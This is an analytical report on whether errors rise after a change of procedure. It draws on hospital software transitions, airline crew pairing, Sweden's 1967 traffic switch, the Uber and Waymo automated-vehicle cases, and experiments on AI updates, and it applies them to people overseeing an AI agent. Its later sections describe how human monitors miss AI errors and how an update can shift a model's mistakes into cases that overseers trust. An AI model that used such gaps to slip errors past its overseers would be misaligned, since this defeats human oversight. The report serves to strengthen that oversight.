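Errors linked to harm were about equally common in both periods, at 1.45 per 1,000 orders on paper and 1.55 with software. This is only partly reassuring, because the rates rest on 14 errors in one period and 26 in the other. By a simple calculation, such small numbers are compatible with anything from a drop of almost half to a doubling. The panels also mostly treated a lack of documented harm as a lack of harm. They could therefore have missed the effects of an unnoticed overdose, since nobody would have ordered the test that would reveal them.

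### The same hospital four years on

In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) used data from the same hospital to test whether errors caused by unfamiliar software disappear as people get used to it. Two pharmacists reviewed the potentially harmful errors from the first 70 days, one year and four years after the software was introduced. They classified an error as technology-related if the software's design or functions had very probably contributed to it, including through the new ways of working the software required.

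The first row below gives their raw rates. The other two follow from their counts by subtraction and division, without any adjustment.

| Potentially harmful errors per 100 orders | First 70 days | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-related | 1.47 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Other | 3.23 | 2.50 | 1.45 |
| Total | 4.70 | 3.37 | 2.57 |

Technology-related errors fell by an adjusted 40% in the first year, then appeared to rise again. Raban and colleagues conclude that the rate at four years was no different from the rate just after the software went live. That is a little too strong, because their interval runs from 41% lower to 8% higher, which is compatible with a considerable improvement. Their baseline is also the first weeks of the software, not the paper period. Total potentially harmful errors kept falling, and by the fourth year the raw rate was about 30% below the paper period's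 rate of 3.7 per 100 orders.

Still, inexperience cannot explain all the technology-related errors, since some doctors had by then used the software for years. At all three points in time, the most frequent cause was that the software required a way of working that paper had not. For example, a doctor prescribing a drug for a child to take home might accidentally create an order for the ward. Another might forget to refresh the screen and prescribe without seeing a colleague's recent change.

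These errors also tended to be more dangerous. In the first 70 days, the software contributed to 66% (82 of 124) of the errors that the reviewers put in the two highest categories of potential harm, compared with 24% of those in the next category down.

Five years after the software went live, pharmacists entered each of the faulty orders into a test version to see whether it would now help a doctor avoid the mistake. It offered a warning, restriction or other guidance for only 32.7% of them. The hospital had had time to find the weak points in its software, but it had not yet fixed most of them.

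### From one electronic system to another

An overseer will usually move from one software system to another rather than from paper to software. Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023), in *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, reviewed 40 publications on hospitals and clinics that had switched between electronic record systems. Many of the studies covered a single site, and the most common change was from a home-made system to a large commercial one.

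One of these sites was a clinic linked to Weill Cornell Medical College in New York, where 17 doctors moved to a newer electronic record system with more built-in advice and warnings. Researchers checked about 1,300 prescriptions before the change, and about as many again at both twelve weeks and one year after it. The total error rate fell from 35.7 per 100 prescriptions to 12.2 after a year, mainly because doctors stopped using inappropriate abbreviations. But the rate of all other errors roughly doubled, from 8.5 to 17.7 per 100, at twelve weeks. After a year it was 10.2, which was not significantly different from the rate before the change.

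Miake-Lye and colleagues report instead that abbreviation errors rose at first, but they appear to have reversed the finding. The total was highest before the change, when abbreviations accounted for about 27 of the 35.7 errors per 100 prescriptions. If other errors made up 17.7 at twelve weeks and the total was below 35.7, abbreviation errors had fallen to 18 at most. The distinction matters because the other errors became more common while the overall figures made progress look steady.

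The doubling is imprecise because there were only 17 doctors, but it does show that switching between electronic systems can be disruptive even if the new one gives more help. Health Exec's *Case study* reports that the total had fallen to 3.8 per 100 prescriptions two years after the change, by which time the clinic had refined the software and reduced the number of alerts.

Massachusetts General Hospital replaced its home-made systems with a commercial electronic health record in 2016. In *Transition to a new electronic health record and pediatric medication safety*, Whalen, Lynch and colleagues (2018) counted the reports that staff filed about medication problems in children. Staff filed about 26 a month in the year before go-live. The number then rose fivefold and was back at its usual level by the third month. Reports of events that may have harmed a child stayed at about two a month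 throughout.

A fivefold rise in reports does not necessarily mean that errors rose fivefold. Reporting was voluntary, and the hospital encouraged staff who requested a software repair to file a safety report as well if they saw a risk to patients. Extra helpers were on the wards day and night. Whalen and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they could not get the total number of orders from the old systems. The number of harm reports stayed steady, which could mean that staff were reporting more of the smaller problems or that there were more errors that staff caught in time.

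The return to normal also does not prove that the errors had gone after three months. Staff might have grown tired of reporting or learned to work around a fault. But the hospital did fix problems quickly, using a group that at first met daily to deal with problems in children's medication.

Many of those problems had little to do with learning to use the software. It rounded doses in steps that were reasonable for adults but too coarse for premature babies. In the intensive care unit, it could express the dose of the same drug per kilogram of body weight for one child and as a plain amount for another, because the second child weighed more than 40 kilograms. A firm that sees errors rise after a new oversight procedure should therefore look for faults in the screen design before concluding that its overseers need more time.

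Warnings can also become less useful after a change. Miake-Lye and colleagues describe a health system whose new records software produced six times as many drug-interaction alerts as the old software. The health system later halved the number by adjusting the settings. In that study and another, doctors accepted only 7.5% to 13% of alerts. An overseer whose new screen flags most refunds would probably learn to ignore the flags too.

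### Deaths, readmissions and complications

If dangerous errors become more common after go-live, more patients might die. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) looked for a rise in deaths in data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They compared 17 hospitals that had introduced a new electronic record with 399 control hospitals in the same regions, over the 90 days before and after go-live. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control hospitals from the change in the hospitals with new software, so the effect of a bad flu season that hit both groups equally would cancel out.

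They found no significant change in deaths within 30 days of admission, readmissions within 30 days of discharge, or a combined measure of ten kinds of complication. Harvard Medical School also reports the same result for sicker patients and for hospitals that had moved from paper.

The study is large and has proper controls, so it is good evidence against a disaster. It is weaker evidence against a rise in errors, because very few prescribing errors end in death. During the software period of the Australian trial, the panels linked 26 errors to harm in about 2,300 admissions, and most of the harm was minor or moderate. Even if such errors had doubled, the death rate would hardly have changed.

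A change in the death rate would also have had to be large to be detected reliably. Before the comparison with the control hospitals, the death rate in the 17 hospitals rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, or about 108 additional deaths among the 26,453 patients admitted after go-live. Even this rise fell just short of statistical significance. The difference from the control hospitals could easily have been chance, so the rise does not mean that the software killed anyone, but a smaller true effect could have gone undetected.

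According to NEJM Journal Watch, Barnett and colleagues excluded hospitals that had introduced the new record in stages, so their results apply only to hospitals that switched in a single day. In the Australian trial, wards switched over several weeks and patients moved between paper and software. This mixture, which a single-day switch mostly avoids, may have caused part of the rise in errors there, but that is a guess because neither study compared the two ways of switching.

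*Association between Electronic Health Record Implementations and Hospital-Acquired Conditions in Pediatric Hospitals* covers 27 children's hospitals and six kinds of harm, including infections, falls and adverse drug events. Again, none became significantly more common around go-live. But the period counted as "during" the change included the two months before go-live, when the new software was not yet in use, so a short rise afterwards would have been harder to detect.

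The hospitals' monitoring also detected very few drug events, about 0.05 per 1,000 patient-days before the change. The Australian researchers, who searched the records order by order, found 2.66 errors linked to harm per 1,000 patient-days under the paper system, about fifty times as many. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, but monitoring that detects so few events could easily miss a moderate increase.

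Some older studies of deaths among children contradict one another. Han and colleagues reported more deaths after a children's hospital introduced computerised ordering in late 2002. Barnett and colleagues were probably referring to the same hospital when they wrote, in a passage that Health Exec reproduces, that mortality at one hospital had more than doubled in the five months after such a change. Whalen and colleagues add that the increase occurred among children transferred to the hospital. Del Beccaro and colleagues worked with that hospital to avoid its mistakes before introducing the same software at a second hospital, where deaths fell slightly, by an amount that could have been chance. A third children's hospital reported a decrease in deaths after its change.

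The same software preceded a rise in deaths at one hospital and none at another, so the way a hospital introduces it may matter more than the product. The second hospital had learned from the first, which fits this explanation. However, each report covered a single hospital, where a few more very sick children in one period could also change the death rate. The later multi-hospital studies make it unlikely that new software normally causes a jump in deaths, but they do not show that Han and colleagues were wrong about their own hospital.

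### How long the disruption lasts

The longest continuous record comes from Intermountain, a US health system that changed its electronic health record region by region. Miake-Lye and colleagues describe how researchers followed 41 measures every month for six and a half years. They compared four hospitals and 39 clinics that had made the change with two hospitals and ten clinics that had not yet.

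Emergency patients waited longer immediately after go-live, but waiting times returned to normal within a year. Blood pressure control among people with diabetes worsened in all four regions with data and recovered in two of them after 7 to 16 months. New patient visits and laboratory test orders dropped and had not recovered by the end of the study. The ten measures of patient safety followed no common pattern across the regions. An organisation that tracks only one measure could therefore conclude that the transition was over in weeks, in a year or not at all, depending on the measure.

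Miake-Lye and colleagues also report a set of letters for these patterns, which came from a two-year survey of doctors' opinions of their new record. The letters describe a graph of performance, so a rise in errors appears as a dip. The original survey did not count errors, but the letters fit many of the error counts quite well:

| Shape | What happens after go-live | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | No clear change | Deaths in the 17 Medicare hospitals over 90 days |
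| U | Worse, then back to the old level | Potentially harmful errors in the Australian trial after one year |
| J | Worse, then better than before | Wrong-route errors in the same trial |
| L | Worse, and still below the old level at the end | Duplicate orders in the same trial |

The L shape was the most common in the survey. The doctors' opinions fell after the change and then improved gradually, but after two years they were still less favourable than before. Opinions may recover more slowly than performance. The shape also depends on when the researchers stop counting. Potentially harmful errors in the Australian hospital form a U if counting stops after one year and, on the raw figures, something closer to a J if it stops after four.

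A few measurements taken far apart can mislead. Liao, Rabinovich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of medication errors with implementation of electronic health record technology*, counted errors in an adult intensive care unit that moved from paper to software. They found 1,972 errors per 1,000 patient-days before the change, 2,592 two months after it, 2,388 after 21 months and 1,669 after 25 months.

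The results could mean that the staff took about two years to learn the system, but other changes may also have affected the number of errors. Patients were considerably sicker at two months than before the change, which can add errors, although Liao and colleagues allowed for this in their model. The drop of 30% between months 21 and 25 is hard to explain by learning, because people who have used a system for almost two years do not usually improve that fast. Something else probably changed, such as the patients, the staffing or the software. One measurement in between might have shown a steady decline, or a rate that went up and down for no lasting reason.

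Errors also shifted between professions, which the total does not show. Prescribing errors made up 44% of the total before go-live and 18.5% after 21 months. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives a fall of about half, from roughly 870 to 440 prescribing errors per 1,000 patient-days, but errors in giving the drugs increased. The two most common problems after go-live were doses that the pharmacy had not supplied and doses given more than an hour early or late. Barcode scanning began on the same day as the new record, and it may have revealed late doses that nobody would have spotted on a paper chart. Researchers who counted only prescribing errors would have seen the improvement but missed the increase in errors when drugs were given.

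Liao and colleagues also cite a study by Weant and colleagues in a neurosurgical intensive care unit, where medication errors rose by 450% in the first month while errors that harmed patients fell. This and the fivefold rise in reports at Massachusetts General suggest that very large early increases consist mostly of minor errors or reflect better reporting. The increases were smaller where researchers reviewed the orders or prescriptions directly. Two to three months after go-live, the more relevant kinds of error had increased by between about a third and 100%, and these increases had mostly faded after a year. No study measured error rates often enough between those two points to show when they fell.

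### How closely prescribing resembles oversight

If misses at the mail-order firm rose in the same proportion as potentially harmful errors in the Australian trial, the overseer would let through about three harmful actions a week instead of two. That would add between 7 and 12 misses over ten weeks. The two kinds of work differ in several ways, so this is a rough guide at best.

The doctors in these studies wrote orders, whereas an overseer judges an AI system's proposals. The closest equivalent to an overseer missing an error is a prescribing error that nobody on the ward notices. In the Australian hospital, staff noticed a larger share of errors after the software went live, so there is no sign that their checking got worse. But they had missed more than 90% of errors when orders were on paper, so it could not have declined much.

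A move from paper to software also brings benefits that a new oversight procedure may lack. Typed orders are legible, and a menu can leave out a route of administration that would be dangerous for a particular drug. These improvements begin on the first day and offset some of the errors that people make while learning. The error total in the first 70 days of the Australian trial may therefore have stayed flat because the improvements offset the learning errors. A firm that only moves its buttons or adds a second signature could see the learning errors without those improvements. The New York clinic is closer to that case because its doctors already prescribed on a screen, and errors other than abbreviations doubled there.

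An overseer may learn new software in less calendar time than a doctor. Staff on all the wards in the Australian trial together produced 16,734 orders in the software period. The mail-order overseer alone handles 10,000 proposals in ten weeks, so she will know the new buttons long before most doctors would. But only about 200 of those proposals are harmful, and she seldom finds out which ones she missed. She could become quick and confident with the new screen within days without getting better at catching a stolen account.

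## Accident investigations and traffic records

The hospital researchers counted thousands of errors but seldom learned how a particular one led to harm. Accident investigators, by contrast, may spend more than a year on a single crash, going through recordings, interviews and company files, and they can often tell which safeguard was missing and why nobody noticed the danger in time.

Accident investigations don't show how often the same change went well. Suppose 100 mail-order firms cut the number of overseers on each shift from two to one, and a thief then takes over a customer's account at three of them. An investigator who visits those three, but not the 97 where one overseer was enough, will find an overseer working alone every time and may well blame the cut. But if another 100 firms kept two overseers and three of them also lost an account to a thief, the cut probably made little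 difference.

National accident statistics also cover the days on which nothing went wrong. They give less information about causes than investigations do, and a rise in errors may not show up in them, because most errors on the road or in the air do no damage.

### Crews on their first day together

Airline captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls. While one flies, the other, much like an overseer, runs the checklists, watches the instruments and has to speak up if the first makes a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, examined how well crews did this between 1978 and 1990. Its *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents in which the agency had named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor.

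In 31 of the 37 accidents, someone in the cockpit failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. In 17 accidents, the captain made a bad decision and the first officer did not object. More than half of those decisions were failures to act, such as not breaking off an unstable approach. When a captain carries on as before, the first officer has no sudden movement to react to.

Of the 15 accidents for which the NTSB had the information, 11 happened on the first day that the captain and first officer flew together. Of the 16 for which it knew whether the two had flown together before, seven happened on their first flight together.

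These shares mean little until one knows how common first days are. If airlines formed new crews every morning, every accident would fall on a first day. The NTSB therefore asked four airlines how long their crews had stayed together in one randomly chosen month of 1993. A crew that stays together for ten flights has one first flight in ten, so the average length of a pairing gives a rough estimate of the share of first flights. Let *a* be the share of accidents that fall on first days and *b* the share of all working days that are first days. Then

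accident rate on first days ÷ accident rate on later days = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

The first two columns below contain the NTSB's figures, and the third follows from the formula.

| | Share of accidents | Share of ordinary days or flights | Implied accident rate compared with later days or flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day together | 73% (11 of 15) | 6.8% and 30.3% (two airlines) | 38 or 6 times as high |
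| First flight together | 44% (7 of 16) | 2.8% to 10.5% (four airlines) | 7 to 27 times as high |

Even the lower ratios are large and unlikely to be due to chance. If 30.3% of days were first days, chance alone would put 11 or more of 15 accidents on first days less than one time in a thousand.

A bigger worry is that for 22 of the 37 accidents, the NTSB did not know whether the crew was on its first day. Investigators may be more likely to record that two pilots had just met than that they had flown together all week. If none of the 22 had happened on a first day, the first-day share would drop from 73% to 30%, no higher than at the airline with the shortest pairings. On the same assumption, first flights would still have about twice the accident rate of later ones. This assumption is extreme, so the true ratios are probably higher, but we cannot tell from the data by how much. The comparison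 figures also come from only a few airlines, several years after most of the accidents.

Some of the extra risk in new crews may come from inexperience. Just over half of the first officers were in their first year in that position, and newcomers may change partners more often. However, the NTSB cites a 1986 NASA experiment in which crews flew the same simulator scenario, and those who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than those who had not. The experiment included flights that went well, which accident records leave out.

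In the accident records, neither the number nor the type of errors was related to how well the crew knew each other. This is unsurprising, because the NTSB could only compare crews that had crashed or come close to it. If familiarity helps pilots catch errors before they become dangerous, the benefit occurs on flights that are not investigated.

The study is most relevant to an organisation whose new oversight procedure puts people into new pairs. The pilots were following familiar rules with an unfamiliar partner. A mail-order firm that starts to require a second signature creates the same situation, and its second overseers may initially be slow to contradict the first. The NTSB wanted new first officers to practise challenging captains during their first supervised flights, instead of watching from a spare seat.

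### Sweden changes sides

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The change closely resembles the swapped keys in the fruit-packing experiment, because drivers had the same cars and mostly the same roads as the day before, but their old habits would now take them into oncoming traffic.

Yet the accident count does not seem to have gone up. The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011) gives 125 reported accidents on the first Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, and no deaths attributed to the switch. Rare Historical Photos reports that motor insurance claims fell by 40%. According to Pillar to Post (2020), accidents were down for about two years and then returned to their earlier level.

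These are popular accounts, not official statistics, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Over the first two months, fatal accidents were far below their usual rate, but the overall accident rate was about normal. A 40% fall in claims is hard to reconcile with that, unless the fall was brief or had a cause other than fewer accidents. The best-supported conclusion is that deaths fell for a while and accidents overall did not rise.

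Lower speeds probably explain part of the pattern. Sweden temporarily reduced its speed limits, which would reduce deaths more than accidents because slower collisions are less likely to kill. Sweden also banned non-essential traffic from one to six on the morning of the switch, according to Wikipedia's *Dagen H*. At ten to five, any vehicle still on the road had to stop, move carefully to the right-hand side and stop again. This made the first minutes safer, but it cannot explain the following two months.

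Publicity made sure that drivers knew about the change. Knowing would not have been enough by itself, as it wasn't for the students with swapped keys, but a driver who is also frightened of the change can slow down and look twice. 99% Invisible partly credits drivers' excessive caution for the smooth start. According to Rare Historical Photos, the switch made driving feel much riskier than people were willing to accept, so they overcompensated.

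If caution was the main cause of the dip, accidents should have risen again as people relaxed. The reported return to earlier levels fits, although two years is a long time for drivers to stay extra cautious about driving on the right. Safer driving conditions could also explain a long dip. Sweden rebuilt junctions and added one-way streets, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which gives drivers a better view when overtaking on a road where they keep right. Those benefits should have lasted, but growing traffic may have hidden them in the totals. Nobody can separate these causes without official figures on both accidents and distance driven.

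A flat accident count is also compatible with more driving errors, because

accidents = distance driven × errors per kilometre × share of errors that end in an accident.

Suppose that after the switch, drivers drifted to the left twice as often as they had made comparable mistakes before, but lower speeds and alert oncoming drivers cut the share of errors that ended in an accident to a quarter of its earlier level. Accidents would halve even though drivers were making twice as many errors. There is some evidence that old habits did cause errors. Swedish research on the changeover found that drivers who were in new surroundings at the time of the switch made fewer errors than those who stayed where they were, but made more when they returned to familiar roads. Familiar surroundings apparently brought back the old habit.

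So Sweden is a good counterexample to the claim that a change of procedure must lead to more accidents, but a weaker one to the claim that it leads to more errors.

An overseer using a new screen has less protection against error than the Swedish drivers had. She does not fear for her life, and if she approves the wrong address change, nobody can prevent the harm as an oncoming driver might by swerving. If the redesign is small, little on the screen may remind her that anything has changed. She also cannot slow down if 1,000 proposals still arrive every week, unless her manager temporarily reduces the number, as air traffic authorities do when they change control systems. A manager who wants the Swedish result would have to take deliberate steps to encourage caution and give overseers more time.

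Iceland made the same switch a year later, but a country that small probably has too few fatal accidents in a month for a rise or fall to mean much.

### A test car with one person instead of two

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a closer parallel to AI oversight than anything in aviation or ordinary traffic. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo on public roads. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake, the same kind of live monitoring described for the mail-order agent.

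Shortly before 10 p.m., a pedestrian began pushing her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The driver was looking down towards her phone, and looked up about one second before the car hit and killed the pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the driver's account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

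Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The person in the driver's seat watched the road, while the person in the passenger seat had a laptop, monitored the car's path and noted unusual events. In September and October, the company gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It had installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and it told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

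In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors the company's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of drivers and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It blamed all three on a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. The statement does not mention the move from two people to one, though the NTSB says in its findings that the risk of testing such a system depended on having backup safeguards.

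The claim that a second person would have prevented the death is an inference. When the cars carried two people, the one in the passenger seat spent part of the time looking at a laptop, and might have missed the pedestrian too. A colleague seems more likely to have discouraged the driver from watching television, or reported her for it.

That second possibility matters because of how the company supervised attention. It banned phones and filmed the driver with a camera in each car. Managers said they checked the videos at random but could not document how often. They also said checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The company encouraged people to report their colleagues, but once each driver worked alone, no colleague was in the car to see a violation. The change therefore removed a second observer and, very probably, many of the reports that would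 have prompted a manager to look at the video.

In the checks it did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

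Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's system did not brake in an emergency if it calculated that braking could no longer prevent the crash. The driver's attention was the main protection left, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

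The crash does not look like a mistake made while learning a new procedure. The driver had switched to training for the single-person role on 25 October 2017, almost five months before the crash. After finishing her training, she had completed the same test route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system as a factor. She had also first trained for the passenger seat, so she had few old habits from the driver's seat that could have led to a mistake.

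A longer transition period would therefore have done little good, because the new procedure lacked a safeguard, and learning the steps better would not have added one. Practice may have made matters worse, since the person in the driver's seat has more reason to relax after each uneventful trip.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. It put two people in each car again, and this time the one in the passenger seat also had to watch the road as a backup. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, and everyone had to take a break after two. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking on, changed its own software and set up a separate safety department. It also limited testing to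 a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

These measures make sense given the investigation, but the company introduced them together, so nobody can isolate the effect of the second person. The investigation also cannot show whether cars with one person had crashed more often per mile than cars with two.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Some driverless cars now have no one inside to take over. If the software is unsure, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who may be in another state. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in which an assistant answered such a question.

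On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers had to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming from the opposite direction stopped, and its system then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to indicate whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

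This was a miss, in the terms used for the mail-order firm. The software had stopped in the right place and sent the right question, but the assistant, whose job was to catch the software's errors, introduced one. It is unclear why, but the assistant may have misread the picture, received a poor one or answered too quickly.

There is no known link to a change in the assistants' work, and the NTSB's preliminary account mentions no recent change in their procedure or training. The car's software, however, had changed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US car safety regulator, NHTSA, says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again too early. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before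 the wrong answer.

An update like that could affect remote assistants even if their instructions stayed the same. If the cars became more careful around buses, they might have sent the assistants more questions, or different ones. But this is speculation, so the case is not evidence that errors rise after a change of oversight procedure. To test the idea, investigators would need to know how many such questions the assistants answered before and after the update, and how many they got wrong in each period.

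Senator Markey's office asked seven developers of automated vehicles, including Waymo, how often remote assistants step in, and all seven refused to say. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the wrong answer in Austin was one in a hundred answers or one in a million.

Regulators have also continued to look into the school bus problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November the car safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall has worked.

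## Studies of people overseeing AI systems

Researchers would have to count errors week by week, from before go-live to the end of the transition period, to find out whether overseers err more after a change of procedure. Nobody seems to have published such a count. A search of research preprints in late 2026 found no studies of overseers' errors after a procedural change. The search did not cover agent approval, content moderation, medical image reading and remote vehicle assistance separately, so a study may exist in one of those fields. Companies may also have unpublished counts.

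Recent studies mostly show how well people oversee an AI at one point in time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer on a person's behalf. The agent's display listed its steps, with summaries in between. People who used this display to check the agent's work missed small errors that had large effects.

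*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose them. At the mail-order firm, checking that the order number matches would be a generic check, and it would not reveal a thief who had reset the customer's password an hour earlier.

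These studies make it plausible that overseers would not notice a rise in their own misses, but they cannot show whether a change of procedure causes such a rise. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, examines which outputs a system sends to human reviewers, but not what the reviewers decide. It also repeated some runs five months later under a model name that did not fix the version, so it cannot separate the effects of its settings from the effects of time. An organisation that uses a model name of this kind could give its overseers a different system without anyone announcing a change.

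The lack of data matters because many organisations depend on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### When an update moves the AI's mistakes

The closest experiment changed the AI but not the people's instructions. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, hired online workers to play a game with an AI called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, Marvin classified an object as defective or not. The worker could accept the answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

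Bansal and colleagues assigned the defects at random, so workers could not learn to recognise them. They could only learn where the AI, Marvin, failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and square. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, so accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). A worker who accepted only when Marvin was right would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

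After 75 rounds, Bansal and colleagues raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI system in their experiment, to 85%. For some workers, Marvin still made mistakes on the same kind of object as before. For others, it made mistakes on only some of those objects, such as small blue squares, so everything that had been safe to accept was still safe. For the remaining workers, it began to fail on some objects it used to get right. These workers earned less than those whose Marvin had never changed, even though their version was more accurate. The update disrupted their play, and their scores then levelled off again before the game ended.

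The workers went through a small-scale transition period even though the rules and the screen stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues attribute the drop to workers having to relearn where Marvin failed. They published the full work as *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.

To measure how far an update disturbs what people have learned, they define its compatibility as

*C* = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

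Suppose the old version of an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, and 72 of these are the same cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 |

Compatibility is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9, and eight cases that used to be safe are now wrong.

In the Marvin game, those eight cases can halve a worker's earnings. A worker who knows exactly where the old version failed and does not adjust after the update still accepts the same 80 answers and computes the other 20 herself. Her earnings per 100 cases fall from $3.20 to $1.60, because 72 right answers earn $2.88 and eight wrong ones cost $1.28. She gains nothing from the 18 corrected cases, since she still computes them all. She would have earned more, $2.00, by ignoring what she knew about the old version and accepting every answer.

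Once she learns the new pattern, she can earn $3.60. Compared with before the update, she loses $1.60 per 100 cases while she works from the old pattern and gains $0.40 per 100 afterwards. She therefore needs four cases after relearning to make up for each case before it. If the developer updates the AI often enough, she may never recover the loss.

A compatibility of 0.9 is no higher than chance would produce here. The new version is right on 90% of all cases, so if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, it would also be right on 90% of the cases the old version got right. A firm should therefore compare an update's compatibility with the new version's accuracy. If the compatibility is lower, the new version's mistakes are concentrated where the old version was reliable, which is where overseers are least likely to look.

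Bansal and colleagues also calculated compatibility for programs that predict whether a convict will reoffend, a hospital patient will die or a borrower will fail to repay. They trained the first version of each program on 200 examples and the new version on 5,000. The new versions predicted better overall, but their compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right.

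Ordinary updates may be less disruptive, because few developers go from 200 examples to 5,000 in one step. The paper also reports how well each program ranked cases by risk rather than the share it got right, so readers cannot compare the scores with chance.

Developers can train for compatibility. Training normally works by minimising a penalty *L* for errors. Bansal and colleagues add a term *D*, which is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old version got right, and minimise

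*L* + *λD*.

If *λ* is 1, an error on one of those cases counts double. With a simple type of classifier, updates could become noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point the loss grew.

An incompatible update does no harm if all its new mistakes fall in cases that the overseer already checks carefully. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors are among elderly patients. The mail-order firm could look for this problem by running both versions of its agent on the same past cases. If the new version gets small refunds wrong that the old one got right, and overseers approve small refunds at a glance, the firm should warn the overseers before the new version goes live.

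The Marvin experiment probably underestimates how long relearning takes in real oversight. The workers immediately saw the result of every decision in money, whereas the mail-order overseer gets so little feedback that she may learn nothing about the new agent from 75 cases. However, she can sometimes recognise a bad proposal from the customer's record, while the workers had no way to judge an object themselves. The new pattern of mistakes also involved three features of an object instead of two, which may account for part of the drop, since patterns with more features were harder to learn.

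Later research suggests that people are slow to notice when an update makes an AI worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that even a brief notice of an update can help repair trust after a failure. Firms should apply that finding carefully, because overseers who regain trust in an unreliable agent will miss more of its errors. An update notice is useful if it identifies the cases in which they should distrust the agent.

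Rumours of an update might also affect how people behave. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), a study of unannounced changes to face recognition software, points out that people may act differently just because they believe a model has changed.

Because overseers differ in what they trust, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the training penalty to individual users. In tests on existing data, this considerably improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility for some users and worsened it for others, depending on the method. Personalization would be awkward for a firm whose overseers all work with the same agent, because different people would get different versions.

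An update can change the amount of checking as well as its difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. If the mail-order firm switched from the system that needs less review to the one that needs more, its overseers would have to review 392 of 1,000 proposals instead of 296, about a third more.

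### Early unfamiliarity and later habituation

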